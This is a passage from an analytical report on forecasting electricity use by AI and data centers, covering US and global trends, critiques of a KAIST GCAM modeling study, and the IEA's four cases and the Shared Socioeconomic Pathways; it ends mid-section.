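Data centers in the United States used about 60 TWh of electricity a year from 2014 to 2016. Shehabi and colleagues date the start of the rise to 2017, when the total number of servers began to grow and servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, became numerous enough to affect total electricity use. Use reached 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) revised the estimates for recent years slightly downward and put 2024 at 192 TWh, or 4.7 percent of US electricity.

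The latest global figures come from two sources that use different methods. Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026) gives the IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025 and an estimate by the research firm Gartner of 565 TWh for 2026. Gartner's own figure for 2025 works out to 447 TWh, so its estimate implies growth of 26 percent, compared with 16 percent if growth is measured from the IEA's figure.

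| Period | Area | Average yearly growth in data center electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | World | 0.7% |
| 2014–2018 | United States | 7% |
| 2018–2023 | United States | 18% |
| 2025–2026 | World | 26% |

Like the point forecasts, the Berkeley laboratory's 2016 scenarios for US data centers up to 2020 missed the turn. Electricity use stayed constant in the "Current Trends" scenario and fell in others. The laboratory's later estimates for 2018 to 2020 are higher than all of these scenarios, even though the 2016 study overestimated use in 2014 by about 10 TWh. The scenarios varied how efficiently operators would run their equipment, but the unexpected change was a new use for computing. A set of scenarios can fail in the same way as a point forecast if none of them varies the factor that changes.

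The laboratory had faced the opposite problem a decade earlier. Its 2007 study followed a doubling of electricity use and, as Shehabi (2025) recalls in *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*, raised the question of whether use would double again by 2011, but growth slowed almost to nothing.

### Which signs came early

Total electricity use is a late indicator, because a small component can grow very fast without moving it. If AI servers account for a share *a* of electricity use, then

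growth of the total = *a* × growth of AI + (1 − *a*) × growth of the rest.

In Gartner's figures, electricity use by AI servers grows from 95 TWh in 2025 to 175 TWh in 2026, an increase of 84 percent, while the rest of data center use grows by 11 percent. Because AI servers made up 21 percent of the total in 2025, they contribute 18 of the 26 percentage points of total growth. With a share of 2 percent, the same 84 percent increase would have added less than two points. Nobody could have reliably detected such a small increase in a total that the Berkeley researchers later revised by 10 TWh.

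The shift to rising electricity use appeared in parts of the data center sector before it appeared in the total. The power needed to train the leading AI model more than doubled every year in the decade to 2025, according to Modern Power Systems. AI training was therefore already in the demand-dominant regime in the late 2010s, while the total electricity use of the world's data centers was still flat. Sales of GPU servers would also have shown the shift, as would the number of physical servers, which had barely grown while virtualization was spreading.

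Another sign is that companies now use efficiency gains differently. According to Shehabi, they used much of these gains to cut waste in the flat years, whereas better GPUs now lead directly to larger models.

Because data centers cluster, their growth also affects regional electricity figures more than national ones. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) reports that this rise took a decade, and data centers account for 96 percent of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales since 2020. Nationally, their share of electricity use rose from 1.9 percent in 2018 to 4.7 percent in 2024.

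Measures of service, such as web traffic, are much less useful. Huber and Mills cited web traffic that was doubling every three months, but traffic also kept growing in the years when electricity use was flat. Koomey (2021), in *Our new article published today in Joule*, warns that growth in data traffic does not necessarily mean growth in energy use. The number of servers and their power draw are more closely tied to electricity use.

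In 2016, even good indicators would not have justified a confident forecast of the switch, because GPU servers could have remained a specialty product. But their growth was reason enough to add one scenario in which they did not.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

EPRI and Epoch AI's 2025 forecast for AI training simply extrapolates a trend. The power needed for the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, and extending that rate gives 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs in 2030. Because the trend is in power itself, it already includes past improvements in chips, so the forecasters do not have to predict efficiency separately. They do have to assume that companies will keep finding larger models worth the money. The top of the range is four times the bottom, a difference equal to about 21 months of growth at that rate.

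Data from 2026 fit this forecast so far. In Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power capacity of a single data center doubles every ten months, which is growth of 2.3 times a year. The forecast levels are also plausible. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026. Growth of 2.2 times a year from there would lead to about 12 GW at the end of 2030, and reaching the lower figure of 4 GW would require growth of only 1.7 times a year.

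However, this is a loose check. A site can host other work besides one training run, and a run can use several sites. Epoch AI has examined how a 10 GW run could be spread over a dozen sites. The record for data centers also extends to 2028, so part of it is construction plans. And two years of agreement is too short a period to establish whether the trend will last until 2030.

On July 21, 2026, the energy research firm BloombergNEF forecast 194 GW for US data centers by 2035. Its *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) describes this as an 83 percent increase on the firm's December 2025 forecast. That earlier forecast was 106 GW, which Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) called conservative next to those of Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and others, although it was already 36 percent above the firm's April 2025 forecast.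 Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* works out the April figure as roughly 78 GW. BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 thus grew about 2.5-fold in 15 months.

BloombergNEF's main reason is that developers announced another 101 GW of projects after December. Much of the forecast's instability comes from its reliance on a list of known projects. Companies have not yet announced most of what they might open in the mid-2030s, so a list compiled in 2026 is a better guide to 2029 than to 2035. Forecast capacity grows by about 20 percent a year from 2025 to 2030, when it reaches 118 GW, and then by only 10 percent a year to 2035. Limits on power supply may explain part of that slowdown, but part may occur only because the list includes few projects for those later years.

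The project list can also overstate what will be built. Of the 100 largest projects, 52 belong to companies that have never built a data center. Those 52 projects total 87 GW, almost exactly the amount by which BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2035.

BloombergNEF also published a second scenario, based on expected sales of AI chips with no other constraints. In it, the United States receives 207 GW by 2033, 63 GW more than in the main forecast. This gap is more informative than either number alone because it implies that power supply, rather than chip supply, will limit US data centers by then. The gap could close if, for example, operators replaced old chips sooner or sent more of them abroad.

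The Berkeley laboratory's latest scenarios all rise steeply, just as its 2016 scenarios were all flat or falling. Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Assuming higher utilization and idle power for AI servers that answer users' requests raises the result by about 21 percent, the largest effect of any single factor they tested. But even the bottom of the range requires growth of 18 percent a year from 2024, which was the average rate from 2018 to 2023. Smith and colleagues left out technological breakthroughs, market shifts and power shortages because they considered it speculative to quantify them. That is defensible for a reference forecast, but it means the range gives no warning of another regime switch.

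### One to three years ahead

There is a good case for trend extrapolation over short horizons, because its error is small at first even when it misses a regime switch. In 2018, growth was about to rise from 7 percent a year, its rate over the previous four years, to an average of 18 percent. A forecast that extended the 7 percent trend would have been about 9 percent too low after one year, 25 percent after three and 39 percent after five. Refitting the trend every year would have reduced the error without requiring any knowledge of AI. The Berkeley scenarios of 2016 contained more engineering knowledge but no mechanism that could produce the rise.

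Short-term trends also have a physical basis, because most of the equipment that will run next year is already in place or on order. Smith and colleagues consider chip forecasts especially uncertain beyond the period covered by orders, which is six months to two years. Shehabi puts the limit at three to four years for forecasts that also use construction under way, and calls anything beyond that "anyone's guess".

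A simple trend can even beat expert judgment. In June 2025 a research group at S&P Global forecast that US data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, would need 58 GW from the grid by the end of the year. The actual figure was 64.4 GW, up 25 percent in a year and nearly triple the level of 2020. The forecast was 10 percent too low and implied growth of about 13 percent, half the actual rate. Extending the average growth rate from 2020 to 2024 would have given 63 or 64 GW. Utility Dive reported that capacity at the end of 2025 also exceeded BloombergNEF's forecast, by 16 percent. These results cover a single year in which the trend happened to continue, but they suggest that experts expected a slowdown too soon.

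Scenarios without probabilities cannot be scored this way. They also add little over one or two years, when most of them still differ by less than the uncertainty about current use. They become more useful as the horizon approaches the time it takes to develop a data center, which BloombergNEF puts at 5.3 years for the largest cloud companies and 8.4 years for other developers.

Extrapolations for AI alone are reliable for a shorter period, because errors compound faster. If growth in the power used by the largest training runs fell from 2.2 to 1.5 times a year, an extrapolation of the earlier trend would be 47 percent too high after one year and more than three times the actual figure after three. A utility supplying a site for these runs therefore needs to consider a break in the trend from the second year on.

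## An AI computing sector in GCAM: the KAIST study of 2026

Extrapolating a trend works for a few years at most, but power stations last for decades. Kim and colleagues, four researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), used GCAM to map the regimes of AI electricity use in the United States up to mid-century. Their study is a short workshop paper, and readers can reproduce several of its main results with a pocket calculator and so see where the boundaries on its regime map come from and which assumptions they depend on.

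### How the model sets demand for computing

GCAM already contains industries such as cement, aluminum and chemicals, and Kim and colleagues modeled AI computing in the same way. The new industry sells computation, measured in FLOP, and competes with homes and factories for electricity. Its electricity use is given by the identity E = S × γ, where S is the computation it sells and γ is the energy intensity of compute.

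The researchers did not enter a forecast of S. GCAM calculates it from an equation that JGCRI's *Documentation for GCAM* gives for all industrial services:

D<sub>t</sub> = D<sub>t−1</sub> × (Y<sub>t</sub> / Y<sub>t−1</sub>)<sup>a</sup> × (P<sub>t</sub> / P<sub>t−1</sub>)<sup>b</sup> × (N<sub>t</sub> / N<sub>t−1</sub>)

D is demand in period *t*, Y is income per person, P is the price of the service and N is population. The exponents *a* and *b* are the income and price elasticities, the percentage changes in demand when income or price, respectively, rises by one percent. The study's central values are *a* = 2.5 and *b* = −0.7, so a one percent rise in income increases demand for AI computing by about 2.5 percent, and a one percent rise in price reduces it by about 0.7 percent.

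The equation has no term for better AI models, new products or adoption by new users. If income, prices and population all stayed constant, demand for AI would too.

The price of computing includes the cost of electricity and non-energy costs such as chips, buildings and staff. Kim and colleagues estimated the non-energy costs from published figures on data center investment. As a check, they also calculated them as two to four times the energy cost and got similar amounts.

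For efficiency they used three paths:

| Path | Assumption | Efficiency improves each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Energy per FLOP never changes | 1.00 |
| Slow | Performance increases "by roughly 180% per decade" until 2100 | 1.06 or 1.11 |
| Rapid | Performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, then stops improving | 1.34 |

The Slow path has two possible rates because its wording is ambiguous. An increase of 180 percent multiplies performance by 2.8, but people also use the phrase to mean a rise to 180 percent of the old level, which is a factor of 1.8.

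The researchers held efficiency fixed and varied one elasticity at a time, setting the price elasticity to −0.2, −0.7 and −1.2 and the income elasticity to 1.6, 2.5 and 3.5. They then tried income elasticities of 4, 8 and 10 on the Slow and Rapid paths. That comes to about 14 runs, compared with thousands in the large GCAM ensembles. That can be enough when only three inputs vary, but they never varied the price elasticity together with efficiency.

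### Results at fixed efficiency

In the central scenario, with efficiency fixed and an income elasticity of 2.5, AI data centers in the United States use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. The 2050 figure is about 10 percent of the country's electricity that year, which implies that total US electricity use roughly doubles from its 2024 level and that most of the increase comes from outside AI.

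Changing the income elasticity affects AI's electricity use far more than changing the price elasticity, which moves it by no more than 5 percent in either direction. According to the labels on Kim and colleagues' charts, electricity use is 146 percent higher than in the central scenario at an income elasticity of 3.5, and 56 percent lower at 1.6.

The demand equation explains both income results. These runs differ only in the exponent *a*, so if prices barely change, the ratio between two runs is the total rise in income raised to the difference between their elasticities. The paper does not include this calculation, but it is easy to do. If income multiplies by 2.46 over the period, then

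2.46<sup>3.5 − 2.5</sup> = 2.46, an increase of 146 percent

2.46<sup>1.6 − 2.5</sup> = 0.44, a decrease of 56 percent.

The first line is used to set the value of 2.46. The second is an independent test, which the formula passes. GCAM's detailed modelling of fuels, land and power plants therefore had almost no influence on these two numbers.

The date of the result is also doubtful under the same formula. Kim and colleagues describe the increase of about 150 percent as a mid-century outcome. But in their central scenario electricity use doubles between 2030 and 2050, and since efficiency is fixed, computing must double too. At an elasticity of 2.5, income must then rise 32 percent over the 20 years, or 1.4 percent a year, and slightly less if population also grows. At 1.4 percent a year, income would take 65 years to multiply by 2.46.

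For income to reach that level by 2050, it would have to grow about 9 percent a year between 2023 and 2030. The labels more likely describe a date late in the century. If income grew 1.4 percent a year from 2023, an elasticity of 3.5 would raise electricity use in 2050 by about 45 percent, and an elasticity of 1.6 would lower it by about 29 percent. Income elasticity would still matter far more than price elasticity, but the mid-century range would be much narrower than the paper suggests.

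The central elasticity is fairly high. Kim and colleagues take a range of 1.6 to 2.0 from economic studies of comparable services and describe values up to 2.5 as exploring more aggressive adoption. With an elasticity of 2.0, electricity use would be 36 percent below the central scenario once income had multiplied by 2.46.

### The break-even elasticity

Kim and colleagues plot electricity use for a few elasticities but do not give a formula for the boundary between the two regimes. A simplified version of their model yields one. The arithmetic below, which is not from their paper, holds prices and population constant and assumes, for illustration, that income per person grows 2 percent a year.

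Let income multiply by a factor *g* each year and efficiency by a factor *e*. Computing then multiplies by *g<sup>a</sup>*, so electricity use stays level when *g<sup>a</sup>* = *e*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the break-even elasticity:

*a* = ln *e* / ln *g*

AI is in the demand-dominant regime above this value and in the efficiency-dominant regime below it. For the Rapid path, the value is ln 1.345 / ln 1.02 = 0.296 / 0.0198, or about 15. The table also shows the value for income growth of 1.4 percent, the rate the central scenario implies.

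| Efficiency path | Break-even elasticity if income grows 2% a year | If income grows 1.4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (1.8 times per decade) | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Slow (2.8 times per decade) | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Rapid, until 2035 | 15 | 21 |

Every value in the table is above 2.5, the study's central elasticity. If efficiency improves at any of these rates, income growth alone raises AI's electricity use only if demand responds to income more strongly than the cited literature suggests. The elasticities of 4, 8 and 10 that Kim and colleagues used to locate the boundary are two to five times the top of the range they cite.

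The ambiguity about "180% per decade" also matters. At an elasticity of 4 and income growth of 2 percent a year, computing grows 8.2 percent a year. Electricity use then grows 2.1 percent a year if efficiency improves by a factor of 1.8 per decade, but shrinks 2.3 percent a year if it improves by a factor of 2.8. Readers have to guess which rate the researchers used to tell which regime an elasticity of 4 belongs to.

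Faster income growth lowers the break-even elasticity. If AI raised income growth to 10 percent a year, the break-even elasticity on the Rapid path would drop from 15 to about 3, but GCAM takes income growth as given, so it does not model this effect.

### When efficiency stops improving

Kim and colleagues find that efficiency gains on the Rapid path delay the rise in electricity use until the gains level off, while on the Slow path demand outweighs the efficiency gains earlier, even though efficiency keeps improving. Whether gains last can therefore matter as much as how fast they are, and they conclude that this can move the boundary by decades.

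The simplified model gives a sense of the dates. Between 2023 and 2035, efficiency doubles about five times, so the energy per FLOP falls 35-fold. After that only demand changes. Electricity use returns to its 2023 level once computing has grown 35-fold, which happens when

*g<sup>a × years</sup>* = 35.

| Income elasticity | Electricity use in 2035, as a share of 2023 | Year in which it regains the 2023 level |
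|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5% | 2095 |
| 4 | 7% | 2068 |
| 8 | 19% | 2045 |
| 10 | 31% | 2041 |

These dates again assume income growth of 2 percent a year. Population growth and falling electricity costs per FLOP would bring them forward somewhat.

The table also shows that "demand dominates" can mean either that electricity use is growing or that it exceeds today's level. Once efficiency stops improving in 2035, the break-even elasticity is zero, so electricity use starts to rise at every elasticity in the table. It then takes another 6 to 60 years to return to today's level. The boundary is therefore 2035 under the first meaning and somewhere from 2041 to 2095 under the second. Growth matters more to a company that sells transformers, while the level matters more to a government deciding whether it has enough power stations.

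The year in which gains stop has a large effect. At an elasticity of 4, each extra year of Rapid improvement postpones the return to the 2023 level by almost four years, so a plateau in 2040 instead of 2035 would delay that return from 2068 to 2087. For the plateau, Kim and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of the limits of chip performance. The result for the second half of the century therefore depends heavily on an uncertain forecast of chip technology.

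### Demand that grows too slowly

With the central elasticity, the Rapid path drives AI's electricity use down to levels that Kim and colleagues call implausibly low, so they treat the path as a stress test. Its efficiency assumption is close to what researchers have measured, although treating the path as a stress test suggests that the assumption is extreme.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examined systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful AI supercomputers when they began operating, from 2019 to 2025. It measured efficiency by dividing each system's peak computing speed by the power its data center required, including cooling. Efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34 a year (90 percent confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43), doubling every 2.4 years, which is almost exactly the Rapid rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data center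 power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, which implies a similar efficiency gain, a factor of about 1.33 a year. The Slow path assumes gains of 6 or 11 percent a year, well below the confidence interval's lower bound of 25 percent.

The Rapid rate may be right partly by luck. Kim and colleagues define it as a doubling of data center performance, not performance per watt. Rahman found nearly the same doubling time for the speed of single chips in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. But a chip can get faster simply by drawing more power. Speed and efficiency have improved at similar rates in recent years, though those rates could diverge.

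Since the efficiency path matches the evidence up to now, the implausible result must come mainly from the demand side. With an elasticity of 2.5 and income growth of 2 percent, computing grows 5 percent a year. Epoch AI's estimate of actual growth since 2022 is a factor of 3.3 a year. To reproduce that from income growth alone, the elasticity would have to be

ln 3.3 / ln 1.02 ≈ 60.

The newer growth estimate of 2.5 times a year would still require an elasticity of about 46. An elasticity of 60 would mean that a customer who gets a one percent raise buys 80 percent more AI computing, which is not a plausible effect of income. The present boom comes from new products, more capable models and companies building ahead of expected sales, none of which are in the demand equation.

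Near-term forecasts of electricity use lead to a similar gap. The Berkeley laboratory's 2026 forecast for US data centers implies growth of 22 percent a year until 2030. For income growth to produce that increase, the elasticity would need to be 13 or 15 with the two versions of Slow efficiency gains and about 25 with Rapid gains. The forecast covers all data centers, and AI alone is growing faster.

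Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their results may seem to differ from reports that project rapid growth in data center electricity use. They attribute this to differences in scope and assumptions, particularly about how quickly efficiency improves and how long the gains last. The elasticities above suggest instead that most of the disagreement is about demand. Even if efficiency stopped improving today, an elasticity of 2.5 would make electricity use grow only 5 percent a year.

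The central scenario nevertheless gives reasonable totals, which Kim and colleagues note are broadly consistent with other estimates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because electricity growth depends only on the gap between the actual elasticity and the break-even elasticity. Fixed efficiency with an elasticity of 2.5 therefore produces the same electricity path as Rapid gains with an elasticity of about 17.5. In the central scenario, demand grows too slowly and efficiency doesn't improve at all, but the effects partly cancel. Electricity data alone can't reveal these errors, so testing the model requires separate data on computing.

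### Why price seems not to matter

Kim and colleagues conclude that price-based policies have limited influence on AI's electricity use. This conclusion depends partly on the price elasticities they assumed. They chose a range of −0.2 to −0.7 based on Goel and colleagues' 2006 work on internet services and Shiva Sankari and Kavitha's 2025 work on Bitcoin adoption, then added −1.2 as a high case. It is an open question whether customers respond to the price of AI as they did to the price of an internet connection 20 years ago.

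The ±5 percent result is also weaker evidence about how customers respond to price than it seems. Raising or lowering the price elasticity by 0.5 changes demand by a factor of (price ratio)<sup>0.5</sup>, so if demand moves by 5 percent, the price of computing in the model must have moved by only about 10 percent. Any elasticity looks unimportant when the price changes so little.

A large shock would have a larger effect. If non-energy costs are two to four times the energy cost, electricity makes up between a fifth and a third of the price of computing. Doubling the electricity price, for example through a carbon tax, would then raise the price of computing by 20 to 33 percent. The fall in demand would depend on the price elasticity:

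| Price elasticity | Fall in demand for computing if electricity costs twice as much |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4–6% |
| −0.7 | 12–18% |
| −1.2 | 20–29% |

Real data centers probably respond even less to electricity prices, because electricity is a smaller part of their costs. Pilz and colleagues estimate that xAI's Colossus, the world's most powerful supercomputer in March 2025, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts. Spread over five years, the hardware costs $1.4 billion a year. If Colossus ran at full power all year, its electricity would cost about $210 million at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. That is 13 percent of combined hardware and electricity costs, before counting buildings and staff. Kim and colleagues also point to high fixed costs and continuous operation, both good reasons to keep expensive chips running when power prices rise. Their conclusion is therefore credible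 for taxes on electricity.

It is not credible for the price of computing as a whole, which depends mostly on hardware. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the performance of leading supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their hardware cost by a factor of 1.9, so the cost per unit of computing fell by a factor of about 1.3. Kim and colleagues give a single non-energy cost per unit of computing, with no decline over time. If they had let it fall at the measured rate, and customers had paid correspondingly less, lower prices alone would have increased demand by 6 percent a year at an elasticity of −0.2, 21 percent at −0.7 and 39 percent at −1.2, whereas income growth adds only 5 percent a year.

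Falling computing prices can even change the regime from falling to rising electricity use. On the Rapid path before 2035, suppose the income elasticity is 2.5, income grows 2 percent a year and computing prices fall by a factor of 1.3 a year. At a price elasticity of −0.7, computing grows 27 percent a year, and electricity use falls because efficiency improves 34 percent. At −1.2, computing grows 46 percent a year and electricity use rises. The boundary is at about −0.9, inside the range the researchers tested, but they could not have found it because they varied the price elasticity only with efficiency fixed and costs nearly constant. In this version of the model, price response would be one of the most important inputs, although it would still explain only a small part of growth at 2.5 times a year.

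### Units and calibration

The study's value for the energy intensity of compute is 7.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup> exajoules per yottaFLOP. An exajoule is 10<sup>18</sup> joules, or 278 TWh, and a yottaFLOP is 10<sup>24</sup> operations. In smaller units,

7.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × 10<sup>18</sup> J / 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP = 7.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> J per FLOP,

or 77 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. A footnote in the paper treats exajoules per yottaFLOP as equivalent to joules per FLOP, which is wrong by a factor of a million. This appears to be a slip in the text only, since the electricity totals would be absurd if the model had made the same mistake.

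A bigger problem is the value itself, which means that the study's AI industry uses about 50 times as much energy per operation as Colossus. Colossus performs 2.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision on 300 megawatts, or 1.5 picojoules per operation for the whole site. The H100 chip alone needs about 0.7 picojoules per operation, based on Epoch AI's figures.

Part of that gap arises because the figures for Colossus and the H100 assume that every chip works at its theoretical maximum. Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs achieve 40 percent of the maximum, which would raise the Colossus figure to about 4 picojoules if it still drew full power. To reach 77 picojoules, Colossus would have to run at 2 percent of its maximum speed.

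The choice of sources may explain more of it. One of the works that Kim and colleagues cite for the value is a survey of conventional supercomputers by Benhari and colleagues. Scientists rate these machines on 64-bit arithmetic, which takes far more energy per operation than the 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic that AI uses. According to Pilz and colleagues, the survey puts the most efficient machine of 2023 at 65 billion operations per second per watt, or 15 picojoules per operation.

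The researchers also doubled the value they had derived from the literature in all scenarios so that electricity use would match observed statistics. Modelers routinely adjust a model to fit its starting year, and since the factor is the same everywhere, it affects neither the percentage differences between scenarios nor the break-even elasticities. But without the doubling, the central scenario's totals would be about 210 TWh in 2030 and 415 TWh in 2050, so the match with other forecasts is partly due to the adjustment.

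Electricity use is the product of energy intensity and the amount of computing, so an energy intensity that is too high doesn't distort it if computing is too low by the same factor. The amount of computing in the model is far too low. Dividing 1.5 exajoules, the central result for 2030, by the energy intensity gives about 19,500 yottaFLOP. Three computers like Colossus could do almost that much in a year at full speed. The US systems in Pilz and colleagues' dataset could already do about 29,000 yottaFLOP a year in March 2025, and the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. This check doesn't undermine the study's electricity figures, but it shows that the FLOP figures are too low to use in forecasting how much computing AI developers will have.

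### After the boom

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified AI industry does not distinguish between types of workload, data center designs or ways of deploying AI. They calibrated the elasticities for the United States and want other researchers to check them in countries with different electricity prices and habits. They also leave local grid constraints and regional differences in power generation to future work, although these affect where companies build and how much carbon dioxide results.

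The study's best defense is that its map concerns the middle of the century, after the present boom has ended. Computing can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long, because it would soon need all the world's electricity. Once most people and companies that want AI have it, spending may depend mainly on how fast the economy grows, as it does for older services. An income elasticity of around 2 would then be a reasonable guess, and an elasticity of 60 would describe only the years when the technology was spreading.

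For such a mature industry, the break-even condition is more useful when solved for the efficiency gain that keeps electricity use level. With income growth of 2 percent a year, that gain is 3.2 percent a year at an elasticity of 1.6, 4.0 percent at 2.0 and 5.1 percent at 2.5. All three are far below the 34 percent of recent years and slightly below the slower reading of the Slow path. If demand does settle down in this way, AI's electricity use will rise only if efficiency gains fall below these rates, so a planner in 2040 would do well to watch chip efficiency closely.

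This defense works for the direction of change after the boom but not for the amount of electricity, which depends on how long the boom lasts. AI's power needs have recently grown about 1.8 times a year, and three more years at that pace would multiply them by almost six. Raising the income elasticity from 1.6 to 3.5, the full range the study tests, multiplies electricity use by 5.5, and only after income has risen 2.46-fold. The boom's end date is therefore at least as important as the elasticity, the study's main focus, but none of the scenarios varies that date. Kim and colleagues chose to let GCAM calculate demand instead of imposing what they call an arbitrary time series. A version for planners would need to impose a time series for the boom years, try several end dates, and let income and prices determine demand after that.

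## Fixed scenario sets: the IEA's four cases and the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

Many researchers who need a path for data center demand borrow one from a published set of scenarios. One such set is the four data center cases of the IEA, an intergovernmental organization that advises on energy. Another is the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), the climate research storylines whose assumptions the largest GCAM ensemble recombined. Both sets consist of a few named futures that their authors chose in advance, whereas researchers using the ensembles described earlier generate thousands of runs and then look for patterns.

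### The IEA's four cases

The IEA published its four cases in April 2025, and *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) revised them a year later. In the Base Case, the central projection, AI keeps spreading and investment stays strong, but shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections limit how fast companies can build. In the Lift-Off Case, AI spreads faster, and suppliers and governments gradually clear the bottlenecks. In the Headwinds Case, AI spreads more slowly and earns too little, so investment weakens, while local obstacles delay construction. The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for AI and other digital services as the Base Case but meets it with less electricity, for example by using smaller models.

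The table gives the projections in TWh, starting from the 485 TWh of 2025.

| Case | 2030, first edition | 2030, revised | 2035, first edition | 2035, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | – | 833 | about 700 | 942 |
| High Efficiency | – | 868 | about 970 | 1,013 |
| Base | 945 | 945 | about 1,200 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | about 1,250 | 1,008 | over 1,700 | 1,637 |

Most of the older figures come from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Two are inferred. The Lift-Off figure for 2030 is based on the statement that electricity use tripled from its 2024 level, and the Base figure for 2035 is based on the statement that Lift-Off ended about 45 percent higher than Base.

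The IEA calculates these totals by counting servers. For each type of server it estimates the average power draw:

power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

A hypothetical server that draws 300 watts when idle and 1,000 watts at full load, and is busy half the time, would average 650 watts. The IEA adds storage and network equipment, then multiplies by PUE to include cooling and other overheads. It takes the number of new servers from the computer industry's shipment projections, which cover about five years. In the Base Case, manufacturers ship 2.2 times as many AI chips in 2030 as in 2025.

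This method suits a forecast of electricity use, but it doesn't calculate how much computation the servers perform. Readers therefore can't work out how fast computing and efficiency grow in each case, which they would need to know to place the cases on a map of the demand-dominant and efficiency-dominant regimes.

The cases are also close together in 2030, when the highest is only 21 percent above the lowest. Even in Lift-Off, despite its name, growth in electricity use slows slightly in the revised numbers, from 17 percent in 2025 to an average of 16 percent a year from 2025 to 2030.

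The High Efficiency Case depends heavily on companies closing their own server rooms, which its name does not suggest. In 2035, data centers use 180 TWh less in this case than in the Base Case. Those that companies run for their own use consume 197 TWh less, while large cloud sites and rented facilities consume 17 TWh more. Closing server rooms helped keep electricity use flat in the 2010s, but it is a one-time saving, so the case provides little evidence on whether efficiency could keep up with AI demand in the long run. Better software and smaller models presumably contribute too, since the remaining sites take over the extra work with hardly any more electricity.

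### How the IEA revised the cases in 2026

The Base Case hardly changed, although the largest technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by about 75 percent in 2026. Spencer and Singh judged that physical limits would offset the extra spending. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, and the price of computer memory rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. For the same reasons, they cut the Lift-Off figure for 2030 by about a fifth, which brought it close to the Base Case.

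The IEA describes the Headwinds Case as "largely unchanged", but the case's figure for 2035 rose by about a third, and the case changed regime. In the first edition, electricity use leveled off at around 700 TWh after 2030 because more efficient equipment offset most of the extra use, which put the case almost exactly on the boundary between rising and falling use. In the revised edition, use grows 2.5 percent a year from 2030 to 2035. None of the four cases now reaches the boundary, so someone who sees only the new set could easily conclude that continued growth is certain.

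The range for 2035 also narrowed, from about 1,000 TWh to about 700 TWh. This is odd, because Spencer and Singh write that uncertainty widens after 2030 and that growth might exceed even their highest case.

In November 2026 the IEA raised its central figure. According to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), data centers use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 in the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the policies governments have set out. That is about 6 percent above the Base Case and almost equal to Lift-Off. The comparison is inexact because the new figure is rounded and comes from a scenario for the whole energy system. Still, a single update within the same year was about as large as the gap between the central and highest cases. Planners should therefore not treat the range of the four cases in 2030 as a margin of error.

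### The five pathways of climate research

The SSPs cover much more than energy. Each combines a story about society with projections of population, income and urbanization.

| Pathway | Storyline | Cutting emissions is | Adapting to climate change is |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainability: countries cooperate, and people consume less energy and material | easier | easier |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road: past trends broadly continue | moderately hard | moderately hard |
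| SSP3 | Regional rivalry: countries turn inward, incomes grow slowly and population grows fast | harder | harder |
| SSP4 | Inequality: a rich, high-tech minority lives alongside a poor majority | easier | harder |
| SSP5 | Fossil-fueled development: incomes and energy use grow fast | harder | easier |

Researchers arranged the pathways along the two axes shown in the last two columns. The SSPs deliberately leave out new climate policy so that modelers can add a carbon price or an emissions limit to any of them. As a result, a study of carbon prices and a study of flood damage can start from the same population and income figures, and another researcher can combine their results.

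This framework has no separate category for data centers, which models usually count as part of commercial buildings. Fan, Wilson and colleagues (2026) projected their energy use separately up to 2050 in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*. They identified three main periods since 2010, each with a distinctive trend in demand for data center services or in efficiency, and combined these patterns with projections of how far economies and daily life move to digital services. Their projections of global data center energy use in 2050 range from 1,800 to 5,000 TWh across the five pathways.

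From the IEA's 485 TWh in 2025, electricity use would have to grow by an average of 5.4 percent a year to reach the lower figure and 9.8 percent a year to reach the upper one. Demand therefore outgrows efficiency over the whole period in every pathway. Electricity use could still level off or fall for some years, which a range for a single year can't show.

### More uncertainty within the sector than between the pathways

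Fan and colleagues' most important finding for AI forecasting is that changes in demand and efficiency within the data center sector produce a wider range of electricity use than the differences between the SSPs do. They note that most studies based on the SSPs find the opposite.

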